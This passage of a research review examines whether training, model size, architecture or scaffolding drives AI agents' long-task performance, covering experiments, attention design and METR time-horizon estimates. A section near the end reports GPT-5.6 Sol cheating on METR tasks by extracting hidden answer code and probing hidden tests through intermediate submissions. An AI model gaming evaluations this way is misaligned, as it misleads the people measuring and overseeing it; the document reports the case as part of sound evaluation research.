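Percentages exaggerate this interaction because all the models started near zero. The three models' odds of success (successes per failure) rose from 0.07, 0.14 and 0.25 after SFT to 0.54, 1.00 and 1.69 after RL with the best reward. RL multiplied the odds by about seven at every size. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied them by about three, both before and after RL. On this measure, the effects of size and RL were nearly independent, and neither made the other unnecessary.

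Training could still make up for a large difference in size. The smallest model with RL beat the largest with SFT alone, 34.9% to 19.7%. It also beat Kimi-K2.5, a far larger model that had no special training for TravelPlanner and succeeded less than 15% of the time. If the trend in odds continued beyond 7 billion parameters, a model would have to be about 13 times larger to match the effect of RL.

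The choice of reward mattered much less than size or the presence of RL. The best and worst rewards differed by 3 to 6 points at each size, and with 1,000 test requests some of that could be chance. Smaller models gained more from elaborate methods, so here a larger model did replace some engineering. At 1.5 billion parameters, DAPO and another variant of GRPO, both of which push the model to explore more, raised the success rate from 30.1% to about 37%. At 7 billion, they lowered it from 62.8% to about 58%.

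The mix of training tasks had a larger effect. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 25.9% after training only on hard requests, 45.3% after training only on easy ones and 49.9% after training on both. Unlike in the arithmetic experiment, training on easy and hard tasks together worked well without putting them in any order. This may be because SFT had already raised success rates enough for RL to find some good plans.

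Specialised training also made the model worse at answering factual questions. After RL with credit for every requirement, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.7% on seven sets of questions that it could look up in Wikipedia, down from 41.9% after SFT. A trip with nine tool calls is a short task compared with the hours of work in AREX-2, so training may make up for a different amount of model size there.

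Larger models also do better in command-line results. Zou and colleagues list Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for several training collections that other groups applied to models of more than one size.

| Training collection | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| CLI-Universe | 14 billion: 23.0 | 32 billion: 33.4 |
| SkillSynth | 14 billion: 19.9 | 32 billion: 29.6 |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 14 billion: 20.2 | 32 billion: 27.4 |
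| TerminalTraj | 14 billion: 19.1 | 32 billion: 22.0 |
| LiberCoder | 32 billion: 19.5 | 235 billion: 31.0 |

The larger model did better in all five cases. On a revised version of the test, training on Zou and colleagues' own trajectories added 13.9 points for a model with 27 billion parameters, 13.1 for one with 35 billion and 15.0 for one with 122 billion. Larger models benefit from long trajectories too, so a small model trained on them should be compared with a large model that has had the same training.

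The generation of the base model can matter more than its size or training on long tasks. Qwen3.5-27B scored 41.6% before any of this training, higher than every model in the table, including the one with 235 billion parameters. Those models come from the older Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 series. Alibaba's changes between generations could include more data, better data and its own training on agent tasks, so the higher score doesn't clearly favour either scale or targeted engineering.

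### A small model against trillion-parameter models

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* makes the boldest claim for training over size. It says that Agents-A1, a model with 35 billion parameters, performs as well as models with a trillion. Agents-A1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. It started as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and went through three stages of training.

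The team started with **fine-tuning on long trajectories**, collecting about 100,000 that averaged 45,000 tokens. To make search tasks, its software followed links from one wiki page to the next, wrote a question whose answer was the last page, and removed names that would give the answer away. Models that the team describes only as "strong" answered the questions using real web searches, and the team discarded wrong answers, guesses and very short attempts. Other trajectories came from machine learning contests, science problems and simulated tools.

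The team then **trained separate specialist versions** of the 35-billion-parameter model for search, science, following instructions and using tools. For example, they trained the search specialist with RL on about 2,000 questions that an earlier version sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. For tool use, they reused just 64 hard tasks many times.

**Distillation** then combined the specialists into one model. Agents-A1 made its own attempt at a task, and the specialist for that subject supplied its probabilities for each next token. Training brought the two sets of probabilities closer together by reducing

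$$\ell = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\;\sum_{u \in S_t} \bar{p}_{\text{student}}(u)\,\log\frac{\bar{p}_{\text{student}}(u)}{\bar{p}_{\text{teacher}}(u)}$$

where R is the set of positions that the student wrote itself, and S_t contains the specialist's most probable tokens at position t. The bars mean that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 over those tokens. Because the student writes the attempt, it gets guidance in the situations it actually reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. Ordinary fine-tuning shows it only the situations that the teacher reached.

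The long trajectories produced most of the gains in search. On BrowseComp, the score rose from 61.0% to 74.6% after the first stage and to 75.5% by the end. But the first stage lowered some other scores, and distillation's main effect was to reverse those losses. On IFBench, which tests whether answers obey exact instructions, the score fell from 70.2% to 68.7% after the first stage, then rose to 80.6% by the end.

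The team compared Agents-A1 with three leading models from the first half of 2026. An asterisk marks scores where Agents-A1 had tools and the larger models did not.

| Test | Agents-A1 | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 (web search) | 56.4 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 42.3 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 80.6 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| HiPhO (physics contests) | 46.4 | 41.1* | 38.7* | 43.3* |
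| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 79.0 | 73.0* | 76.0* | 78.0* |
| FrontierScience-Research | 40.0 | 17.9* | 13.3* | 26.7* |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 75.5 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.3 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 56.1 |
| MLE-bench Lite | 43.9 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 72.7 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 79.8 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 |

Agents-A1 beat all three larger models on five of the 16 tests in the full comparison (the first five rows here) and trailed every rival with a reported score on six. In three of its five wins, the larger models had to work without tools, so the comparison isn't like for like. The team explains that tools can make models worse if they haven't trained with them. Of the other two wins, one was on SEAL-0, by 1.4 points over DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other was on IFBench, which requires a single answer and little long-horizon ability, and the team had trained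 one of its specialists on that kind of task.

Agents-A1 lost by the most on MLE-bench Lite, where agents work for up to 12 hours and long-horizon ability should matter most. It trailed its rivals by 18 to 29 points, even though the team had trained it on similar Kaggle contests. The team attributes the gap to the need to keep a stable goal, remember past decisions and avoid repeating experiments. Three months later, AREX-2 scored 81.8 on the same test with 27 billion parameters, so size can't have been an absolute barrier. But AREX-2 was given written advice in its context, and the rivals' scores came from another group's tests.

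Such comparisons are also imprecise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on MLE-bench Lite is 63.6 in the Agents-A1 comparison and 54.5 in *AREX-2*. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Alibaba reported 81.2 on τ²-Bench, while the Agents-A1 team measured only about 33 in its own run. The team suspects that differences in the test software explain the gap. It also says it drew tools for its training tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, two of its 16 tests. Good results on those two are therefore weaker evidence of general ability, though this doesn't mean the team trained on the test questions.

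Agents-A1 greatly improved on its starting point and came close to much larger models in search and customer service, but it didn't match them on the longest engineering tasks. Nobody trained a trillion-parameter model on the same 100,000 trajectories, but the Terminal-Bench results suggest that a larger model would also have improved.

### Where the cost of scale goes

Several of these small models learned from much larger ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved Zou and colleagues' tasks, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The travel agents began by imitating DeepSeek-V3.2, and Agents-A1 and AREX-2 learned from models that their developers don't name. A supporter of scale can reply that size produced the ability and distillation only copied it into a smaller model.

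The objection is strongest for Agents-A1. Its specialists were no larger than the student, so the last stage didn't compress a large model. But the first stage drew on outside models, and it accounted for almost all of the gain on BrowseComp. At 45,000 tokens each, 100,000 trajectories contain about 4.5 billion tokens, some of them from web pages and tool results. Producing them takes far less compute than pretraining a trillion-parameter model, but it requires such a model to exist already.

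In the travel study, imitation (SFT) accounts for a smaller part of the gain. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.1% to 19.7%, and practice then raised it to 62.8%. But practice depended on imitation, because without SFT the models would have had almost nothing to learn from when only success was rewarded. After SFT, even the smallest model would have succeeded at least once in about 44% of its groups of eight attempts.

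Other experiments show that models can improve without a larger teacher. GLM-4.6 gained 3.4 points on average after training on its own pull-request trajectories, and the arithmetic curriculum and Seq-RL used only the models' own attempts. Trajectories from a larger teacher also don't guarantee much improvement. The same GLM-4.6 data added only 1.2 points to each of two Qwen3 models with about 30 billion parameters, and 0.4 to the smallest one.

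None of these exceptions produced a small model that matched the best large ones over a broad range of long tasks. The base models may also have learned from other developers' models, since DeepSeek found answers from OpenAI's models in its own pretraining data. Distillation can make an existing ability much cheaper to use, which matters a lot when an agent has to run for hours. To go beyond what any existing model can do, a developer still needs practice with reliable feedback, a better base model, or both.

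## The part played by architecture and context management

Training on long tasks helps only if the network can use distant text and the hardware can process it efficiently enough. Both depend on the model's architecture. When a task doesn't fit in even a large context window, developers also have to decide what to keep in the window.

The architectural question began with length generalisation, which means success on problems longer than those in training. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether size alone would produce it. They fine-tuned Google models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters on two simple tasks. One task, parity, was to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones, with training strings of about 10 to 20 digits and test strings of up to 40. The other was to work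 out the final value of a variable in a short program. Every model was nearly perfect at the training lengths and got rapidly worse beyond them. The largest model, with about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest, did hardly any better.

The models apparently learned to count all the ones at once instead of going through the string digit by digit. That shortcut works for totals that appeared in training but not for larger ones. Fine-tuning on worked solutions, which write down the running result after each digit, didn't solve the problem. Settings such as the learning rate strongly affected results on longer strings even when they made no difference at the training lengths, so a developer who tested only short problems couldn't tell which settings were better.

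Worked steps did help when Anil and colleagues put them in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. After a few short examples about flipping a coin, a model with 128 billion parameters could often keep track of 20 flips. Larger models did better, so more parameters helped with this method, although they were useless with the other.

Researchers later found other ways to extend a skill. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, to add numbers of up to 16 digits. With this training alone, the models couldn't add longer numbers. When a model was also trained on related 32-digit tasks, such as working out where to carry, it could often add 32-digit numbers too. Training on copying long numbers didn't have this effect, so the longer task had to use the same skill. Results varied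 a lot between runs that differed only in their random starting values.

Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of a 360-million-parameter model saved at different points in its pretraining, and the later versions generalised better to longer additions and mazes. This qualifies the 2022 result, in which more parameters hadn't helped, because more pretraining data did help here. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, likewise found that large pretrained models behave differently from small ones trained from scratch. In their small models, the method of representing position strongly affected length generalisation, and no single method was best for every task.

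### How a model represents position

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it uses. This comparison does not directly account for how far apart the tokens are.

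Most current models supply that information through rotary position encoding. The network splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it around the centre. For pair r in a list of d numbers, the angle per token is

$$\theta_r = b^{-2r/d}$$

where b is the base frequency, a setting that developers choose. At position m the pair has turned by mθᵣ. When the network compares a query at position m with a key at position n, the common part of the two rotations cancels:

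$$\big(R(m\theta_r)\,q\big)^{\top}\big(R(n\theta_r)\,k\big) = q^{\top}R\big((n-m)\theta_r\big)\,k$$

R is a rotation by the angle in brackets, so the result depends on the distance between the tokens, not on their absolute positions in the text.

Meta's Llama 2 has 128 numbers in each list, a base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096 tokens. Its fastest pair turns by 57 degrees per token and completes a circle about every six tokens. Its slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle, so it turns by only 27 degrees over the training length. At a distance of 8,192 tokens it would turn by 54 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training. According to the review *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), 36 of the 128 numbers belong to pairs that don't complete a circle within 4,096 tokens. Those pairs are the most likely to cause problems on longer texts.

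Raising the base slows the rotation, mostly for the pairs that were already slow. With a base of 500,000, the slowest pair turns by less than 5 degrees over 32,768 tokens, well within the range it covered before.

### Extending the window

In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed how much this setting can matter. They continued to train Llama 2 on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens and asked it to repeat the first sentence of a text. With the original base, the model couldn't repeat a sentence from more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back, even after extensive training at the new length. With a base of 500,000, the 7-billion-parameter model could do so across the full 32,768 tokens.

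Unseen angles can't explain the first result, because the longer training included them. Xiong and colleagues suspected that the original base makes attention fade too much with distance. Whatever the cause, changing the base, a single number, removed a limit that more training alone had not. The change barely affected average prediction error. On books, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell only from 6.55 to 6.32.

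The new context window didn't require many long documents either. When the researchers removed most of the long texts from Llama 2's own data mix and filled the sequences mainly with short ones, the model kept most of its improvement. Long output, by contrast, improved because of a few thousand long answers, so learning to use distant context and learning to write at length apparently need different data.

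The developers also did not have to train at full length from the start. A model that spent 80% of its training at 4,096 tokens and the rest at 32,768 used 40% less compute than one trained on long sequences throughout, and did about as well.

Model size also helped. On a multiple-choice test about long passages, the extended models' scores rose from 43.2 with 7 billion parameters to 79.7 with 70 billion. But the extended model with 13 billion parameters scored 57.6, while the original Llama 2 with 70 billion scored 53.0. The original could read only 4,096 tokens of each passage, so it lacked some of the evidence, and the extended model had trained on another 400 billion tokens.

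The best RoPE base depends on the target context length. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports that keeping Llama 3's base of 500,000 while extending the context window clearly hurt results. Its final models used bases of 8 million for 64,000 tokens and 128 million for 512,000, about twice the values suggested by a common rule of thumb. Extending the window can also take a lot of compute. Meta used about 800 billion training tokens to extend its largest Llama 3 model from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

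Some methods are meant to lengthen the context window with little or no further training. Position interpolation divides every position by the same factor, so that a text of 8,192 tokens fits the range of angles used for 4,096, but this also blurs the difference between neighbouring words. YaRN, a popular refinement, leaves the fast pairs unchanged and compresses the slow ones. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) found that YaRN without long training behaved much as if the text had been cut to the model's original context length. The model still predicted text well but couldn't retrieve facts from far back.

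Gelberg and colleagues removed the rotary position encoding after pretraining, then briefly trained the models further at the original length. The models could then retrieve facts from texts twice as long as any they had been trained on. Models with no position encoding from the start learned more slowly, so the encoding seems to be most useful early in training. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. The large models of 2026 still mostly rely on training on long texts.

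### Cheaper attention

A long window is of little use if it costs too much. In full attention, every token is compared with all the tokens before it, so a text of n tokens requires

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

comparisons. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. The cost is less dramatic at moderate lengths, because the network does much other work on each token. Xiong and colleagues put the point at which attention becomes the main computing cost for Llama 2 70B at about 49,000 tokens. The growing record that slows down very long answers is called the cache, and it holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

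**Sparse attention** compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines this with compression, merging the cached entries of neighbouring tokens before selecting among them. With a million tokens in the context, V4-Pro uses 27% as much computation per new token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. DeepSeek presents these savings as a way to make long-horizon tasks more practical. It also changed the optimiser and the connections between layers, so comparing the two models' test scores can't isolate the new attention's effect on quality.

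**Linear attention** replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. In a simple version with fixed decay, each new token updates the table S and reads from it:

$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

Here o is the output, and λ, a number below 1, makes old information fade. With 128 numbers per key and value, the table holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is, while a full cache for a million tokens would hold 256 million. But a table of fixed size can't keep everything. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that linear layers are good at knowledge and very short contexts but are much slower than full attention at learning to recall text from more than a few hundred tokens back.

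**Hybrid models** therefore mix the two. Many recent open models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K3, keep full attention in a minority of layers and use linear or short-range attention in the rest, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to keep some full layers, proving that even exponentially more linear layers can add only marginally to what a few full layers can compute.

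The type of efficient layer also matters. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) converted three quarters of the layers in existing models to linear attention, which cut memory use about fourfold at 128,000 tokens while preserving reasoning and long-context ability. Other versions, whose converted layers could attend to little more than the latest 256 tokens, performed very poorly on competition mathematics and on finding a fact in 32,000 tokens. However, those versions also lacked the special training that the linear versions received.

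The choice of linear layer can also affect performance. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, with Kimi Delta Attention. Both correct the table by writing only the difference between the stored value and the new one. Gated DeltaNet fades the whole table at one rate, while Kimi Delta Attention sets a rate for each row. In models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. These gains come from design at a fixed size, but they are much smaller than the differences post-training made in the travel-planning and arithmetic experiments.

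### Claimed and usable context

A model that accepts a million tokens may still use them poorly. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 English and Chinese tasks built on real documents of about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. MiniMax-Text-01, which has a claimed window of 4 million tokens, scored 45.0 out of 100, lower than several models with windows of 128,000 tokens. The test did not cover lengths near 4 million tokens, but a model that struggles with much shorter documents is unlikely to do better near its limit.

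The table shows Alibaba's models. A figure in brackets is the number of parameters a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claimed window | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 128,000 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 128,000 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 128,000 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 4 | 256,000 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 30 (3) | 256,000 | 54.5 |
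| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 30 (3) | 256,000 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 80 (3) | 256,000 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 235 (22) | 256,000 | 67.0 |

*LongBench Pro* concludes that work on long context improves scores far more than adding parameters does, but its figures support a weaker claim. The later 4-billion-parameter model, which has a longer window, beat the older 8-billion-parameter one. But it gained 4.9 points over its predecessor, while an eightfold increase in size added 10.3. The longer window may not account for all 4.9 points, because the later models also had new post-training. In addition, the older models were given the longest documents with the middle cut out.

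Qwen3-Next came within 3 points of a model that has nearly three times as many parameters and uses seven times as many for each token. Its hybrid attention evidently didn't prevent good use of long documents. It also beat the 30-billion-parameter model by more than 4 points while using the same number of parameters per token, though its larger total parameter count may explain some of that lead.

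The best models of 2025 were already fairly insensitive to document length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 on the shortest documents and 71.8 on the longest. Combining information from all over a document remained difficult, and leading models scored about 7 to 11 points lower on tasks that required it than on tasks that depended on one passage.

### Working beyond one window

A larger context window is only one way to support a longer task. Agents can fill even a large window quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens would hold about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. It adds that models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes went badly wrong long before their windows were full.

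The most common alternative is compaction. When the context is nearly full, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise its work so far, then replaces the old text with the summary. This frees space and removes clutter, but also discards details that may matter later. Omitting an unrepaired mistake from the summary could be especially harmful, since agents in the plan-filling experiment did worse when their history hid an error that was still in the plan. With external memory, the agent instead writes notes to files and rereads them when needed, so it can keep exact figures and instructions.

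Sub-agents divide the work. The main agent hands a task, such as searching a large codebase, to another copy of the model, which starts with an empty context and returns only a short result. AgentWrite applied a similar idea to long output by making a separate model call for each paragraph.

Recursive language models, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab proposed in a 2025 paper of that name, let the model decide how to divide a long input. The input stays outside the context window, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search or split it, and can call itself on any piece. A question about a thousand documents might become a thousand short questions and a program that combines the answers. The method handled inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the model's window. As with compaction, though, the result depends on whether the model picks out the relevant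 parts of the input.

### A million steps

The most extreme division of labour so far is MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). MAKER used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models had failed at around ten disks.

Each call to the model asked for a single move. The prompt contained the rule for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The software discarded answers that were badly formatted or suspiciously long. It then kept asking for the same move until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent and all the wrong votes go to one rival, the chance of getting all s steps right is

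$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

If each vote is right 99% of the time, a model that takes one vote per move will almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. Requiring a lead of three votes before each move gives it about a 34% chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves, and requiring a lead of four raises that to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the computation per move rises slowly as the task gets longer.

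MAKER shows that a weak model's errors need not compound, and starting each step with an empty context also prevents self-conditioning. But people supplied both the method and the way to divide the puzzle. The puzzle's current position fits in a line or two and contains everything that matters for the next move. It is also easy to check whether two answers name the same move.

Few ordinary tasks have these properties. A programmer's next step may depend on a conversation from last week or on the reason an earlier attempt failed. Two correct versions of a function can look quite different, which makes votes hard to count. If every copy of the model misinterprets the request in the same way, the majority answer will be wrong. In much long work, the hardest part is working out the steps, which MAKER was given in advance.

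### Whether scaffolds still matter

If elaborate scaffolds added much to strong models, commercial coding agents should clearly outperform simple scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two models. It compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a loop in which the agent acts and sees the result. In Triframe, other copies of the model give advice and rate several possible actions before each step. Claude Code and Codex have much longer prompts and tell the model to keep to-do lists, and Claude Code can also start sub-agents.

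To allow for chance, METR randomly resampled its results many times and compared the time horizons in each sample. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests that Codex was slightly worse, but the evidence isn't strong enough to conclude that it was.

Some of the extra features in Claude Code and Codex may have hurt performance. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 with Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user. Both products suit work in which a person checks in from time to time, whereas METR's tasks leave the agent to work alone. Claude Code's result probably wasn't due to a shortage of tokens, since quadrupling the budget barely changed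 it.

These results are consistent with *AREX-2*, where written advice and extra rounds added 39 points, because METR compared four working loops, all of which gave the model tools and a large token budget. For strong models, useful information and time to work seem to matter more than a complex loop. METR's early measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so no scaffold is best for every model.

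Developers have also begun to train models to do what scaffolds used to do alone. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. A model trained this way can learn which details it will need after a summary, much as Seq-RL taught a model to cope with a cluttered history. OpenAI's description includes no comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacked this training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

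## What drives the rising time horizons of frontier models

Most of the experiments so far used models much smaller than the ones companies sell. For the leading models, outsiders mainly have METR's record of time horizons, which rose from a few minutes in 2023 to roughly 12 hours in 2026. The record is good evidence that agents improved quickly, but much weaker evidence of why.

### From human times to a trend

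METR takes the geometric mean of people's successful times as the length of a task. If nobody attempted or finished the task, a researcher estimates the time. An agent then tries each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR models its chance of success on a task of length t as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where h is the time horizon at 50% success and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, the horizon is h multiplied by (1/4) to the power 1/β. The horizons of 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet correspond to a β of about 1. With that slope, an agent succeeds on about 9% of tasks that are ten times as long as its horizon.

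The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models.

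| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The figure for the period since 2019 on the new tasks uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. Progress sped up on both sets of tasks, but the speedup looks larger on the new set. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

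| Model | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

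The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

### How far to trust the latest figures

The tasks METR uses are nearly too easy to measure the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks are expected to take a person eight hours or more, none is longer than 30 hours, and METR timed people on just five of those 31. It thinks four out of five of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true value. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that measurement was becoming more difficult.

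With so few long tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. The logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming flatter, and a flatter curve predicts more success on very long tasks. When METR counted all these short tasks as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered the horizon to just over 7 hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few public machine learning tasks.

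Cheating can change the measured horizon far more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any other public model run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another case it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave the horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, nine times the length of the longest task. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, and judged from other tests that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

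Equal ratios on METR's scale may also represent unequal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

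The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. If METR overestimated all its human times by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a systematic error in the human times changed horizons by up to a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

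### Why compute and horizon might rise together

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the most explicit case that compute drives the trend. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and an algorithmic factor A:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

If a better method gets as much out of a given amount of compute as the old method got out of twice as much, A doubles. The product AC is called effective compute. Finding better methods requires experiments, which use compute of their own, E:

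$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\varphi}E^{\lambda}$$

Here λ sets how much additional experiments help, and φ sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that methods improve at a rate proportional to A to the power −φ times E to the power λ. That rate can hold steady only if A grows λ/φ times as fast as E, in percentage terms. If companies also divide their research compute R between training and experiments in fixed proportions, the growth rate of the horizon is

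$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\right)g_R$$

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the method stays the same. Whitfill and colleagues argue from the steady growth of both compute and horizon that γ is constant. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/φ. With these values, ten times as much research compute makes the horizon nearly eight times as long. Larger training runs contribute a factor of about 2.8 and better methods a factor of about 2.7. Whitfill and colleagues credit the second factor to compute as well, because their model assumes that experiments limit the search for better methods. Someone who favours engineering could accept this arithmetic and credit that factor to the researchers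 who found the methods.

Much of the argument depends on that assumption. It excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more compute. It also leaves out human researchers, though adding them changes little. In a version with both researchers and compute, halving compute growth still slows horizon growth by about 45%.

The two steady trends could not establish this link without the model. Suppose that compute, research staff and spending on training data all grew exponentially. The horizon would then grow at a rate of

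$$g_Y = a\,g_{\text{compute}} + b\,g_{\text{staff}} + c\,g_{\text{data}}$$

METR's record gives one number for the left side of the equation, and many combinations of a, b and c can match it. For example, OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so a straight line through staff numbers would fit the horizon as well as one through compute.

Targeted engineering alone could also produce steady exponential growth in time horizons. Suppose developers fix enough of each model's most common causes of failure to halve the failure rate every seven months. Under Ord's half-life model, the horizon would then double every seven months, even if the models never got bigger.

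Isolating the effect of compute requires comparing models that differ in compute but not in method. Whitfill and colleagues did this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, whose members differ mainly in size. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single value of γ explained 91% of the variation in horizon within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for some models having trained on more or less data than was ideal for their size.

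This is useful but rough evidence for scale in the strict sense. Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks, and the measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The gains also seemed to level off for the largest models. If that continues, slower growth in compute would delay long horizons by more than the simple model predicts.

At a γ of 0.454, training compute has to grow 4.6-fold to double the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, so scale alone would double the horizon about once a year. METR found that the horizon doubled every seven months over the whole period and about every four months since 2023. Other changes must therefore have contributed a good deal, even when the calculation uses figures from the strongest case for compute.

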